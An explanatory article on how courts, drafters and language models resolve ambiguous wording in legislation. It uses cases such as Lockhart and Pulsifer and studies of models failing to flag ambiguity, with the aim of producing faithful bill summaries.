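# How language models resolve ambiguity when summarizing or comparing legislative text

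## Bill summaries, bill comparisons and ambiguous wording

A bill summary briefly explains in plain words what a proposed law would do. A bill comparison describes what changed between two versions of a bill, or what a bill would change in current law. Legislators, their staff and the public rely on both because few have time to read the full text, and they increasingly get both from AI chatbots. Legal wording often has more than one reasonable reading. A two-sentence summary usually has room for only one, so writing it can involve a legal choice that the reader never sees.

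ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot run on language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict which word is likely to come next. To write a summary, the model starts with the bill and the user's request and repeatedly predicts the next word.

### What a summary has to cover

In the US Congress, the official bill summaries come from the Congressional Research Service (CRS), the Library of Congress' nonpartisan research arm. The U.S. Code requires it to prepare summaries and digests of public bills "without partisan bias", and it has written them since 1935, according to the Library of Congress' *Spring 2023 Program* (2023). An archived Library of Congress page describes an older routine in which CRS wrote an abstract of about 250 words or fewer when a member introduced a bill, then a fuller digest of its effect on programs and current law once a committee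 or chamber had acted. Barbara Perkins, who heads the section that writes the summaries, says in the Library of Congress' *A Congress.gov Interview with Barbara Perkins, Head, Legislative Analysis and Services Section* (2024) that they serve Congress and any American who wants to take part in its work. CRS has run a trial of AI-written summaries, and in March 2026 the Library asked Congress for $5.4 million for an AI platform to analyze legislative data for CRS, as Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026) reports. Members' offices also write summaries of their own proposals, which the statutory duty of neutrality does not cover.

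Many bills consist largely of edits to older laws, so a summary has to account for both the bill and the law it changes. Killion (2022), in *Understanding Federal Legislation*, a Congressional Research Service (CRS) guide for congressional staff, distinguishes freestanding bills, which set out new rules in their own sections, from amendatory bills, which change statutes already in force. The edits take three forms: inserting text, striking text, or striking text and inserting something else in its place (CRS, 2008). A sentence that orders such an edit is called an amendatory instruction.

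Suppose a bill does nothing except replace "may" with "shall" in section 5(b) of an invented Harbors Act. A summary based only on the bill's text would be accurate but useless, because it could describe only the change of wording. "May" can leave room for discretion and "shall" generally imposes a requirement, so if section 5(b) is about inspections, an agency that was free to decide whether to inspect harbors now has to inspect them. A reader needs the Harbors Act as well as the bill to learn this.

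When a bill amends an older statute, the words inside quotation marks go into that statute, while the words outside them stand alone as part of the bill. Killion points out that "this section" can therefore mean different things in different places on the same page, and the House Office of the Legislative Counsel's drafting guide covers the distinction under its own heading. A summarizer that misses which words are quoted can attach a deadline or a definition to the wrong law.

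A redline, which marks the words added to and removed from an earlier text, helps with part of this. House committees attach one to their reports on bills that amend existing law, and staff call it a Ramseyer, after the congressman who proposed the rule requiring it. Making one takes an accurate current copy of the law, which can be hard to get. The House's drafting lawyers said in a statement from about 2014, reproduced by the reference site Budget Counsel, that their own compilations were the only current version of roughly two-thirds of federal law. The House now has software that produces such comparisons automatically. The reader still has to work out what each change does, because a redline makes a change from "may" to "shall" no more prominent than a corrected spelling.

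### Ambiguity, vagueness and silence

A bill can leave a question unanswered in several ways, and a careful summary would treat them differently.

A text is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct readings. If a bill offers grants to "hospitals and clinics that serve rural areas", the phrase "that serve rural areas" may apply to both hospitals and clinics or to clinics alone. A text is vague when it has a single meaning with unclear edges. If a company must report a spill "promptly", an hour is prompt and a year is not, but the cutoff between them is unclear. A text is silent on a point when it doesn't address it at all, as when a bill creates a new license and never mentions the people who hold one under an older act.

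When a bill is silent on a point, the law often supplies a default rule. Killion notes that a provision with no stated starting date takes effect on enactment. When a new act does not address an older one on the same subject, courts try to give effect to both. They find an implied repeal only if the two are irreconcilable, or if the later act covers the whole subject and Congress clearly intended it as a substitute. So a summary that describes the new license as "replacing" the old one very likely describes a repeal that is not in the bill.

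Much ambiguity in legislation is accidental, but some is deliberate. For example, one group of legislators may want grants to reach every hospital while another wants to pay only for rural care, and neither has a majority. Both can vote for "hospitals and clinics that serve rural areas", tell their voters they got what they wanted, and leave an agency or a court to settle the matter later. Sponsors may also leave a point open because an agency will know more about it by the time it matters, or because they run out of time to negotiate. When the ambiguity is part of a compromise, as in the grant example, a summary that chooses one reading misstates what the legislators agreed to.

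### Preserving legal meaning

It is easier to judge whether a summary is faithful by applying it to specific cases. A summary preserves a bill's legal meaning if, for any set of facts, it leads to the same answer as the bill about who must, may or may not do what, and when. Where the bill leaves the answer open, the summary must leave it open too. An account of how a bill changes the law must meet this test for both the law before the change and the law after it.

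The two readings of the grant bill give different results for a city hospital that serves no rural area, so the bill leaves open whether that hospital gets a grant. A city clinic that serves no rural area gets nothing under either reading. Here is how three possible summaries compare.

| Wording | City hospital | City clinic | Effect on the readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill: "hospitals and clinics that serve rural areas" | Open | No grant | |
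| Summary: "hospitals and clinics, provided that both serve rural areas" | No grant | No grant | Narrowing |
| Summary: "certain hospitals and clinics" | Open | Open | Widening |
| Summary: "hospitals and clinics" | Grant | Grant | Replacing |

Narrowing keeps some of the bill's readings and drops the rest. Widening adds readings that the bill's wording doesn't support. Replacing swaps the bill's readings for one that the wording doesn't support. The last summary in the table gives the city clinic money, which no reading of the bill does. The error is easy to miss because the summary, four words shorter than the original, looks like a harmless shortening.

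No short summary of a long bill passes this test for every set of facts, because a summary has to leave things out. The honest way to do so is usually to widen the bill slightly, for example by using the word "certain" to show that conditions exist, so that interested readers know to check the text. Narrowing and replacing do more harm because they give the reader a definite answer and no reason to check it. Hedging everything doesn't help a summary pass the test either, because presenting a plain duty as doubtful also widens the bill.

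### AI in Congress

House staff have had limited permission to use ChatGPT Plus since June 2023. At a hearing in January 2024, a House official said its uses included summarizing reports and transcripts, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers wrestle with congressional use of AI amid rising risk of deepfakes* (2024). By spring 2026, the House had conditionally approved Copilot, Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude, and the Senate had approved versions of the first three, according to Roll Call's *Congress has been slow on AI. This staffer tried his own thing* (2026). The staffer in the title is Zachary Florman, a communications director who built a tool in his spare time that summarizes bills and lists page numbers so users can check the result. In Vermont, state representative Monique Priestley regularly uses language models to summarize legislation and explain it to the public, according to Transformer's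 *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*.

House rules on chatbots are loose. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), a Washington Post investigation, found that House guidance bars staff from giving a chatbot sensitive material, such as constituents' information, and from using one to finalize legislation. No House rule bars staff from having a chatbot write a summary, and most of the staffers the Post interviewed did not know the rules. No one knows how many summaries now start in a chatbot.

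Drafting has attracted more attention than summarizing. In August 2026 Politico reported, based on interviews with eight current and former officials, that AI-drafted bills were straining the House Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose nonpartisan lawyers turn members' proposals into statutory text. One person who had advised the office said its lawyers take longer to repair such drafts than they would to write the bills themselves, according to The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*.

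Politico also cited a 72 percent rise in requests to the office, but Burke did not attribute the rise to AI in the underlying testimony. Burke (2025), in *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*, reported 5,623 requests in the first 60 days of the Congress that began in January 2025, against 3,271 in the same period two years earlier. The number of bills introduced in the House had already climbed from 6,536 to 10,564 over the previous five Congresses. The increase in requests was also much smaller over a longer period. The office received 23,239 requests in the first 13 months, only 5.7 percent more than in the comparable period, according to later testimony by Burke that The Next Web cites. In that testimony, from March 2026, Burke wrote that the office was "bracing for AI to expand our workload", and that text from outside, whether a person or a computer produced it, often takes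 much longer to review. The evidence for a burden from AI therefore comes mainly from what the lawyers and their colleagues say about the time each draft takes, not from the request counts.

These officials describe drafting errors, which are mistakes in text that could become law. Their examples include a citation to the wrong statute and a bill that defines "state" as the 50 states, which excludes Washington, DC, and tribal nations from a federal program. A summarizing error, by contrast, is a wrong description of a sound bill.

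If a bill defines "state" as the 50 states, a faithful summary has to report that the definition excludes D.C. and the territories, even if the sponsor clearly meant to include them. Killion explains that a court may enforce clear language even when it seems unintended, unless the mistake is an obvious technical one. A summary that silently corrected the definition would hide the mistake from the people best placed to fix it. That risk grows if staff know their own bills less well, and Politico's reporting suggests that this is true of staff who draft with AI, according to Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol*. Burke's 2025 statement mentions another gap, a new "formatting only" track that lets offices bringing their own text skip legal review.

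In June 2026, the words "Claude responded:" appeared after a time stamp in a summary on the House Rules Committee's website. The summary described an amendment to the annual defense bill proposed by Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican. A reporter posted a screenshot on June 24, and someone later removed the line, The Advocate (2026) reports. Luna said that her staff had used AI to check the summary's spelling and grammar and that no AI had touched the amendment itself. Press coverage did not always distinguish the summary from the amendment. The New Republic's article, which includes her statement, is titled *MAGA Congresswoman Caught Using AI to Write National Security Bill*.

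The stray line was embarrassing but legally harmless, and a less visible problem remained after its removal. Luna (2026), *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, requires the Secretary of Defense to designate certain border activities as a named operation with its own line in the budget. It covers only activities "in support of civil authorities", and it defines that support to exclude help given to a civilian law enforcement agency. The cleaned-up summary in House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, a list of floor amendments, omits both limits and describes the designation of "Department of Defense activities, support, and operations at the southwest land border".

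Suppose an Army unit flies surveillance for the Border Patrol, a civilian law enforcement agency. The summary's wording would include those flights in the named operation, but the amendment's wording appears to exclude them. As with the "hospitals and clinics" summary, this one omits a qualifier, which makes the rule broader than the one in the text. The House adopted the amendment by voice vote in a large package that could receive at most 40 minutes of debate, so some members may well have known it only through its summary.

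It is unclear whether Claude dropped the limits. The Verge's *Congresswoman denies staff used AI to write defense funding amendment* quotes the words that followed "Claude responded:", and they already lack the limits. But if the chatbot only corrected the language, as Luna says, the staffer's draft may have lacked them too. The comparison also assumes that the House adopted the text as Luna's office submitted it on June 22.

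## How courts and drafters settle ambiguous wording

To preserve a bill's ambiguities, a summarizer must first identify which questions the wording actually leaves unanswered. Lawyers have conventions for this. Some come from judges, who must decide cases even when the law is badly written, and others come from drafters, who try to prevent such disputes. The two sets overlap, but judges can still disagree about a sentence that looks clear to a drafter.

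According to a Congressional Research Service report on how courts interpret statutes, judges often start with the ordinary meaning of the words, as a typical speaker would understand them, and then look at the rest of the statute. They may turn to canons, which are rules of thumb for choosing between readings. They may also consult legislative history, meaning committee reports and other records Congress produced while considering the bill, and ask how the law works in practice. Judges disagree about how much weight each should get. Textualists stick closely to the words, while purposivists ask what problem Congress was trying to solve and are more willing to consult committee reports.

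*Statutory Interpretation from the Outside* (Tobia, Slocum and Nourse, 2022) cites a casebook that identifies at least 161 canons. One of the best known, *ejusdem generis* (Latin for "of the same kind"), limits a general term at the end of a list to things that resemble the items before it. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the Supreme Court considered whether a law against transporting stolen vehicles covered an airplane. The law listed automobiles, trucks, wagons and motorcycles, and then "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". An airplane fits that last phrase taken alone, but the Court held that the law did not cover it. A summary that shortened the list to "stolen vehicles" would remove the words that excluded airplanes.

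### How far a qualifier reaches

An ambiguity similar to the one in the grant bill for "hospitals and clinics that serve rural areas" arose in a real criminal case. Avondale Lockhart pleaded guilty to a federal child-pornography offense. As Kimble recounts in *How Lockhart Should Have Been Decided*, he already had a New York conviction for sexually abusing his adult girlfriend. Federal law set a ten-year minimum sentence for anyone with a state conviction for one of three kinds of crime: "aggravated sexual abuse, sexual abuse, or abusive sexual conduct involving a minor or ward". Lockhart's earlier conviction triggered the minimum if "involving a minor or ward" applied only to the last crime on the list, but not if it applied to all three, because his victim was an adult.

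In 2016 the Supreme Court ruled against him, six to two. Justice Sonia Sotomayor (2016) relied on the rule of the last antecedent, under which a qualifier ordinarily attaches only to the noun or phrase right before it (opinion quoted in Hawkins, 2016). The majority also found support in a federal chapter on sexual abuse that protects adults as well as children. The three state crimes follow nearly the same order, in nearly the same words, as that chapter's headings.

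Justice Elena Kagan's dissent in *Lockhart v. United States* (2016) applied the series-qualifier canon, under which a qualifier after a list of parallel terms normally applies to every term. She wrote that a friend who hopes to meet "an actor, director, or producer involved with the new Star Wars movie" wants to meet an actor from that movie, not from some other film. Kagan admitted that the canon gives way when the items are too different. Someone who wants to meet a President, a Supreme Court justice or an actor involved with Star Wars would be happy to meet any President. She also disputed the majority's comparison of the statute's list of state crimes with a chapter of federal crimes, because the chapter has four crimes where the list has three, and the last item on the list uses different words from the federal heading it supposedly copies.

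The justices also disagreed about a Senate report's summary of the list. When Congress first wrote the list in 1996, the report said it would cover offenders with a prior conviction under "any State child abuse law". Kagan thought this settled the matter, since nobody would summarize a provision about all sexual abuse with a phrase about children. The majority replied that the phrase was just an incomplete description. Twenty years after the summary was written to tell senators what the clause did, it was being used as evidence of what the clause meant. If committee staff now use a chatbot to write such summaries, whichever reading it produces could enter the legislative history the same way.

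Sotomayor wrote for the Court again in *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021), and this time she applied the qualifier to the whole series. Chen (2025) describes the dispute in *Do Linguistic Canons Matter?* A 1991 law penalizes certain calls made with an autodialer, which it defines as equipment that can "store or produce telephone numbers to be called ...", and can also dial those numbers. If the generator phrase limits only "produce", any device that stores and dials numbers is an autodialer, which would seem to include an ordinary smartphone. The Court held that the phrase also limits "store", so a company that sends automated texts to a stored list of customers is not using an autodialer.

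Sotomayor compared the definition to a teacher's rule that students must not "complete or check" graded homework using homework-help websites. No student would think the rule forbids doing homework without a website. Justice Samuel Alito agreed with the result, but SCOTUSblog reports that he objected to the majority's "heavy reliance" on the series-qualifier canon and to its treatment of the canon as a rule of grammar. He replaced "complete" in the teacher's rule with verbs such as "ignore" and "incinerate". The grammar is the same, yet no student would think the new rule allows burning homework without using a website. Readers understand both versions because they know what teachers want.

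His objection matters for the grant bill because a city hospital gets money under the rule of the last antecedent but not under the series-qualifier canon. General knowledge won't settle the question, since a legislature could sensibly want either program. Applying a canon won't settle it either, because the reading depends on which canon the summarizer chooses.

### "And" after "does not have"

An even smaller word divided the justices in the Supreme Court's *Pulsifer v. United States* (2024). Some federal drug crimes carry mandatory minimum sentences. A provision known as the safety valve lets judges go below the minimum for defendants who meet five criteria, and the First Step Act of 2018 loosened the criterion about criminal history. A defendant now meets it if he "does not have" the following:

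- (A) more than four criminal history points, leaving out points from one-point offenses;
- (B) a prior three-point offense; and
- (C) a prior two-point violent offense.

Under the federal Sentencing Guidelines, a past sentence of less than 60 days generally adds one point, a sentence of 60 days to 13 months adds two, and a longer sentence adds three.

Mark Pulsifer faced at least 15 years in prison for distributing methamphetamine. He had two prior three-point offenses, so he had A and B but not C. The government argued that a defendant must not have A, must not have B and must not have C, which disqualified Pulsifer. He argued that the list disqualified only defendants who had all three, so he met the requirement.

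Kagan, now writing for a majority of six, accepted that grammar allows both readings. "Don't drink and drive" forbids only the combination, while a hospital's instruction not to "eat, drink and smoke" before a procedure forbids all three individually. The majority couldn't tell from the grammar which meaning Congress intended, so it looked at what the listed items were.

The majority relied mainly on arithmetic. A defendant with a three-point offense and a two-point offense has at least five points, which is more than four. Anyone who has B and C therefore has A, so on Pulsifer's reading Congress could have deleted A without changing any result. Courts try to avoid readings that make words redundant, a principle called the canon against surplusage. The majority added that Pulsifer's reading would produce strange results. Someone with one three-point offense and one violent two-point offense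 would be disqualified, while someone with five violent three-point offenses could still qualify, because each offense was too serious to count as a two-point offense.

Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissenting with Sotomayor and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, denied that A was redundant. Because some old convictions earn no points, he thought a defendant could have a three-point offense and a two-point offense on his record and still score four or less. The majority answered that an offense worth no points is not a three-point offense. Gorsuch also noted that Congress used "or" in three neighboring criteria where any one item disqualifies a defendant. He added that the government's lawyers had conceded in lower courts that requiring the combination was the more natural reading.

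The argument about A can't be settled from the bill alone because it depends on the scoring rules in the Guidelines, a separate document that a summarizer may never open. The choice of reading affected many people. Gorsuch cited Sentencing Commission figures, based on 2021 data, showing that about 33 percent of drug offenders qualified for the safety valve under the old law. About 44 percent would qualify under the checklist reading and about 66 percent under the combination reading.

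Before the ruling, four federal appeals courts had adopted the checklist reading and three the combination reading, so a defendant with Pulsifer's record could qualify in some parts of the country but not others. The Supreme Court nevertheless held that the provision was not "genuinely ambiguous", because only one of the two grammatically possible readings made sense in context. The majority therefore did not apply the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in criminal laws in the defendant's favor. A faithful summary written today has to give the checklist reading, although one written in 2019 should have left the question open.

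### Summaries of the disputed sentence

Several people summarized this provision before it reached the appeals courts. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *The Revised First Step Act of 2018* (2018), which covers an earlier version of the bill, lists three-point felonies "or" violent two-point offenses as grounds for exclusion. The Supreme Court adopted this checklist reading more than five years later. The summary names the bill's sponsors at the top, and they may well have known what they meant. But a senator who read only the summary would not have learned that the bill could be read another way.

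The Senate Republican Policy Committee's *S.756, Legislative Vehicle for First Step Act of 2018* (2018), a notice to senators just before the vote, also uses "or". It makes a second change by dropping "violent" from the last item. Here is how some past records fare, assuming the defendant meets the other four criteria.

| Prior record | Checklist reading (the law since 2024) | Combination reading | Policy Committee's notice |
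|---|---|---|---|
| One nonviolent two-point felony | Eligible | Eligible | Not eligible |
| Two three-point felonies, as in Pulsifer's case | Not eligible | Eligible | Not eligible |
| One three-point felony and one violent two-point felony | Not eligible | Not eligible | Not eligible |
| Five violent three-point felonies | Not eligible | Eligible | Not eligible |

The first row contains a plain error. It leaves out the word "violent", an omission that no reading of the bill supports. Someone whose only past offense is a nonviolent two-point felony qualifies under either reading of the law, but not under the notice. The notice's use of "or" at least matches the reading the Court later adopted. The missing adjective is also much easier to overlook than the conjunction, which lawyers spent years arguing over.

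Two other summaries, both published by the Congressional Research Service in 2019, left the question open. *The First Step Act of 2018* describes the newly eligible offenders as people with "minor criminal records", and *Federal Mandatory Minimum Sentences* refers to "slightly more serious criminal records". Neither phrase settles whether Pulsifer qualifies, which was right at the time. But the phrases aren't perfectly neutral, because under the combination reading a man with five violent felonies could qualify, and his record would not be minor. The Congressional Research Service's *Drug Offense Sentencing Relief Under the First Step Act*, written after the ruling, more safely reproduces the list almost word for word and then explains what the Court decided.

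The bill-tracking site BillTrack50 shows an AI summary of the earlier bill below a conventional one. Both summaries describe relief for certain drug offenders "with a limited criminal history", and the rest of that clause is also identical. This suggests that the model relied more on the existing summary than on the bill. The copying did no harm here because the phrase is suitably vague, but a model that copied the Policy Committee's notice would have left out the same adjective the notice did.

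### Rules for drafting

Bill drafters follow conventions, many of which exist to prevent disputes like these. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel's drafting guide distinguishes a definition that uses "means", which gives a complete list, from one that uses "includes", which does not. In an invented Harbors Act, "vessel" includes ships, barges and ferries. A kayak may still be a vessel, so a summary that defines vessels as "ships, barges and ferries" narrows the law. Under a matching canon, courts presume that "include" introduces examples.

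"Shall" is used less consistently. American drafters use it to impose duties, as in the change from "may" to "shall" for harbor inspections, but also in sentences that impose none. For example, "There shall be a Harbor Board" creates a board, and "This Act shall take effect on January 1" sets a date. A summarizer that treats every "shall" as a command will report duties that nobody has. The Office of the Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts the British government's bills, tells its drafters to use "shall" as little as possible and suggests "must" for a duty. The same provision can therefore need more interpretation in an American bill than in a recent British one.

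Congress has also set rules for reading its laws in the Dictionary Act, the first section of the U.S. Code. Singular words include the plural and vice versa, unless the context indicates otherwise. The word "person" includes individuals, companies, and other organizations. If a bill bars any "person" from dumping waste in a harbor and the summary refers to "people", many readers will conclude that the ban doesn't cover shipping companies.

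Although the law treats singular and plural alike, drafters have good reason to prefer the singular, because it can prevent ambiguity. In a Supreme Court dissent, Gorsuch borrows an example from two writers on legal drafting. "Charitable and educational institutions" could cover charities and schools separately, or only institutions that are both, while "a charitable and educational institution" has to be both. Summaries tend to use the plural because they describe what a bill does for everyone, so a summarizer can introduce an ambiguity that the drafter had avoided.

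Drafters also break long sentences into lettered or numbered lists, a technique lawyers call tabulation. It works well when a qualifier could apply to more than one item. If the grant bill offered money to "(1) hospitals; and (2) clinics that serve rural areas", no court would apply the qualifier to the hospitals. To cover both, the sponsors could put the qualifier on a separate line after the list or in the opening words before it. A summary usually turns the list back into an ordinary sentence, such as "Hospitals and clinics that serve rural areas", which keeps the words but drops the numbers that made the meaning clear.

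Tabulation did not prevent the dispute in *Pulsifer*, because letters show where each item begins but not how "does not have" applies to them. Kagan cited another federal law with the same layout, a definition of federal offenses that "does not include" military crimes, local crimes in Washington, DC, "and" crimes triable in tribal courts. Readers understand that each of these is excluded by itself. She also quoted a manual on contracts to show that "Acme shall not notify Able and Baker" most naturally means that Acme may notify neither. Gorsuch cited the same manual and the Senate's drafting manual for the warning that drafters should take care with "and" and "or". An opening such as "does not have any of the following" would have avoided the dispute, and is a good phrase for a summarizer to use once the law is clear.

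### When the conventions conflict

In 1950 the law professor Karl Llewellyn claimed that "there are two opposing canons on almost every point". The rule of the last antecedent and the series-qualifier canon are one such pair, and critics have long suspected judges of deciding first and picking the canon afterward. Chen thinks such pairs are a problem only if each canon is supposed to dictate a result, or at least create a presumption. Proverbs also contradict one another, and people still find them useful. He thinks a canon can help by suggesting a reading that the reader had missed.

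Opposing canons would help a summarizer a good deal in finding ambiguous wording. If the city hospital qualifies for a grant under one canon but not the other, the summarizer has found an ambiguity that it may need to warn readers about. A judge also has to choose between the readings to decide the case.

Scholars have tried to rank the canons by asking whether each one reflects how legislators and their staff write or how ordinary people read. Abbe Gluck and Lisa Bressman investigated the first possibility in a survey of 137 congressional staffers from both chambers, published in 2013. Tobia and colleagues describe it as the pioneering study of the canons from inside the legislature.

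The staffers' answers fit poorly with the canon against surplusage. Many told Gluck and Bressman that drafters repeat themselves on purpose, either to be sure of covering everything or because a senator or a lobby wants a particular word in the text. Most also said they rarely or never consult dictionaries when drafting, although judges often use them to decide what Congress meant.

Suppose a bill taxes "equipment, tools and devices". The drafter may have added "tools" and "devices" only to reassure a nervous committee, without intending a separate meaning. A court that tries to give each word its own meaning could still find that "devices" covers software. A summary that says only "equipment" would then match the drafter's intent but misstate the law. Keeping all three words is safer, though it makes the summary duller.

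The survey is weaker evidence against the decision in *Pulsifer*. Kagan distinguished an odd word or stray phrase, which Congress might not notice, from an entire lettered item, the first of three. Staffers' admission that they pad lists with synonyms doesn't show that they would write an entire condition that has no effect.

### Experiments with ordinary readers and lawyers

Judges who rely on ordinary meaning often defend canons as descriptions of how people use language, a claim researchers can test. Tobia and colleagues recruited 4,500 people in the United States, plus a sample of law students. For each canon, they wrote a hypothetical rule that should trigger it and asked participants to interpret the rule. Participants applied some canons without prompting. For example, they tended to treat singular and plural words as interchangeable, much as the Dictionary Act requires.

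The participants also read rules less literally than many textualists assume. They limited words such as "all" and "every" to the things that matter in context, a pattern that has no established place among the legal canons. Visitors to a museum, for example, understand that "everyone must leave by six" applies to the people in the building. A summary of a bill may keep the word "every" but omit the limiting context that someone reading the whole bill would see. However, the experiment used short invented rules, and people may read a real bill full of cross-references quite differently.

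Chen tested whether four canons change how people interpret ambiguous text, using more than 1,500 everyday speakers of English. He found evidence that two of them could: *ejusdem generis* and *expressio unius*, the canon that naming some things implies the exclusion of others. He found no apparent effect from *noscitur a sociis*, under which a word takes its meaning from its neighbors, or from the rule of the last antecedent. The last result gives some reason to question *Lockhart*, where that rule helped to decide a ten-year prison sentence. It doesn't show that the majority was wrong, since people may resist a rule because they already have a firm view of what the text means.

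For the largest of these studies, *Traditional and Computational Canons*, Martínez (2025) collected 180 real disputes in which a judge claimed to follow the plain meaning of a text and preferred one canon to another. He then asked 2,373 lawyers and 4,533 non-lawyers to interpret the disputed words. About three-quarters of participants tended to agree on a reading in a given case, and the court had chosen that reading in about four out of five cases. Lawyers who were paid for accuracy could predict the majority's reading at a similar rate.

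Martínez takes this as evidence that judges who claim to follow the text are mostly sincere, and the results also count against the view that canons don't influence decisions. But a summarizer who always chose the popular reading would have disagreed with the court about one time in five, and about a quarter of readers would have understood the text differently from the summary. In these disputes a judge had called the meaning plain, so agreement may well be lower where judges admit to doubt.

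*Pulsifer* appears to be a case in which the Court rejected the popular reading. Gorsuch cited a survey, submitted to the Supreme Court by outside parties, that gave ordinary Americans a sentence with the same structure as the safety valve. The largest share thought a person was disqualified only if all three conditions applied. But they were judging sentence structure, and the Court majority's best argument came from the content of the list and the arithmetic of the Guidelines. A summarizer who relied on how the sentence sounds would probably have concluded that Pulsifer qualified.

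Martínez also gave his disputes to leading AI models, which predicted the consensus reading about as well as the judges had, but no better.

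## How a language model turns several readings into one

A model that can predict which reading of a bill most people would favor may well give only that reading in its summary, without mentioning that a second one exists. This is partly because of how the model produces text.

### One word at a time

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the bill, the user's request and the text it has written so far. A procedure called decoding then selects one token and adds it to the text before the next step. Greedy decoding always selects the most probable token, while sampling selects one at random, with more probable tokens selected more often.

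Before the Supreme Court decided *Pulsifer*, the safety valve's requirement that a defendant "does not have" A, B and C could be read two ways. A model's summary that copied the phrase would keep both readings, but one that explained whom the law excludes would need to choose a conjunction. "Defendants with A, B or C" gives the checklist reading, and "defendants with A, B and C" gives the combination reading. "And/or" also gives the checklist reading, because it excludes defendants with any or all of the three items.

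Once decoding has selected "or", the model predicts the rest of the summary from text that includes that word. If the summary then gives an example, it will probably describe a defendant with a single disqualifying offense, because that fits the sentence already written. The model could still add a caveat, but nothing in the procedure requires one. Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer and may compare both readings there, but a person who receives only the finished summary won't see that comparison.

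Suppose the model gives "or" a probability of 0.6 and "and" a probability of 0.4. Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, adds up the contribution of each option:

H = −Σ p log₂ p = −(0.6 × log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 × log₂ 0.4) ≈ 0.44 + 0.53 = 0.97 bits

With two options, entropy ranges from 0 bits, when one option is certain, to 1 bit, when they are equally likely, so the model's uncertainty here is close to the maximum. Yet if a thousand people send the same request and the system uses greedy decoding, all of them get "or". With sampling, about 600 get "or" and 400 get "and", and all the summaries are worded with equal confidence. Two colleagues comparing sampled summaries would find that they conflict about 48 percent of the time, which is why repeated sampling can serve as a check. Under either method, someone with a single summary has no sign of the other reading.

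The 0.6 is the probability that a word comes next, not that a court will adopt the checklist reading. A model could give "or" a probability of 0.99, which gives an entropy of only 0.08 bits, for a clause that had divided seven appeals courts. Low entropy shows that the model strongly favors one wording, but the law may still be unsettled.

*Detect Before You Disambiguate* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model's rewording can hide ambiguity from researchers too. A common test for an ambiguous question is to have a model rephrase it several times and see whether the answers differ. But the rephrased versions tend to keep only one interpretation, so the test can miss the ambiguity. Mechanical edits, such as swapping in a synonym or expanding "who's" to "who is", exposed ambiguity better than a model's paraphrases did. A bill summary is also a paraphrase, and it usually changes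 the wording far more than these edits do.

### Length, plain language and training

A length limit makes it harder to keep both readings of the grant bill. "Rural hospitals and clinics" is four words, while the bill's own phrase is seven. A warning that the bill doesn't say whether hospitals must serve rural areas would add a whole sentence. This link is an inference from word counts, not an experimental result. A short summary can still keep both readings, but only if the writer knows which point is ambiguous. For example, "certain hospitals and clinics" is also four words, and it leaves open whether the city hospital qualifies.

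The effect of asking for plain language has been measured on word definitions, though not on bills. Ellinger, Anschütz and Groh (2025), in *Simplifications are Absolutists*, asked five models to define English words with several meanings. They counted a definition as complete if it gave every meaning, mentioned that there were others, or asked for context. With an ordinary request, 69 to 84 percent of definitions were complete, depending on the model. Adding "in simple language" cut this to between 22 and 44 percent, and asking for an explanation for a five-year-old cut it to between 1 and 16 percent. For example, GPT-4o mini's ordinary definition of "bat" covered both the animal and the sports equipment, but its simplified one covered only the animal.

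A one-sentence reminder that some words have more than one meaning recovered part of the loss. It raised the share of complete plain-language definitions from Llama 4 Maverick by 39 percentage points, but it made GPT-4o mini's ordinary definitions less complete. The experiment supports the claim that plain-language requests make models drop meanings. However, it tested lone words, and in a bill the surrounding text often shows which meaning applies, so the results can't be used to estimate how often models drop a legally important reading.

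Training may have the same effect. Developers train chatbots partly on ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate direct answers as more helpful than hedged ones. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, attribute models' tendency not to mention ambiguity to such rewards. Their explanation is plausible, but they compared finished models without varying the rewards, so this link is also inferred.

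Ellinger and colleagues came closest to a direct test. They trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 116 pairs of definitions in which the preferred one was more complete. For words outside the training set, the share of complete plain-language definitions rose by about 26 percentage points. This suggests that training on preferences can strongly affect whether a model mentions other meanings, but it doesn't prove that ordinary preference training caused the omissions.

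### Do models notice ambiguity?

A model could resist these pressures if it recognized ambiguous wording and mentioned it. Most tests of this ability use single sentences or trivia questions. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early one, AmbiEnt, a set of 1,645 examples built with linguists. It identifies ambiguity by whether different readings of a sentence lead to different conclusions. For example, "a city hospital can get a grant" follows from one reading of the grant bill and contradicts the other. Human raters accepted 32 percent of GPT-4's attempts to state the sentences' possible meanings, compared with 90 percent of the linguists' versions.

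Somewhat newer models also did badly on part of this dataset. *Correct-Detect* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B acknowledged ambiguity in at most 21 percent of ambiguous cases, and sometimes in none, even when asked whether the sentence was ambiguous. The sample was small, at 62 pairs of clear and ambiguous examples. Models may still represent ambiguity internally. *Trick or Neat* (2025) found that simple classifiers applied to models' internal representations could reliably separate ambiguous sentences from clear ones, although asking the models directly was unreliable.

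Su and Cardie compared how models respond when asked whether a question is ambiguous with how they respond when simply asked to answer it. They gave 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous, to ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For example, "Who played Annie?" has a different answer for each film version. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly flagged 60 to 80 percent of the ambiguous ones, partly because many of them flagged too many questions, including clear ones. GPT-4 flagged too few, catching only 15 to 27 percent of the ambiguous questions.

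When the same models were simply asked to answer, they typically gave a direct answer more than 95 percent of the time. Even the Claude models, which asked for clarification most often, did so on only about 5 percent of ambiguous questions. The models asked for clarification even less often when given relevant Wikipedia passages. The same could happen with legislation, because someone who wants a summary normally supplies the whole bill, and a long document may also make a request look answerable.

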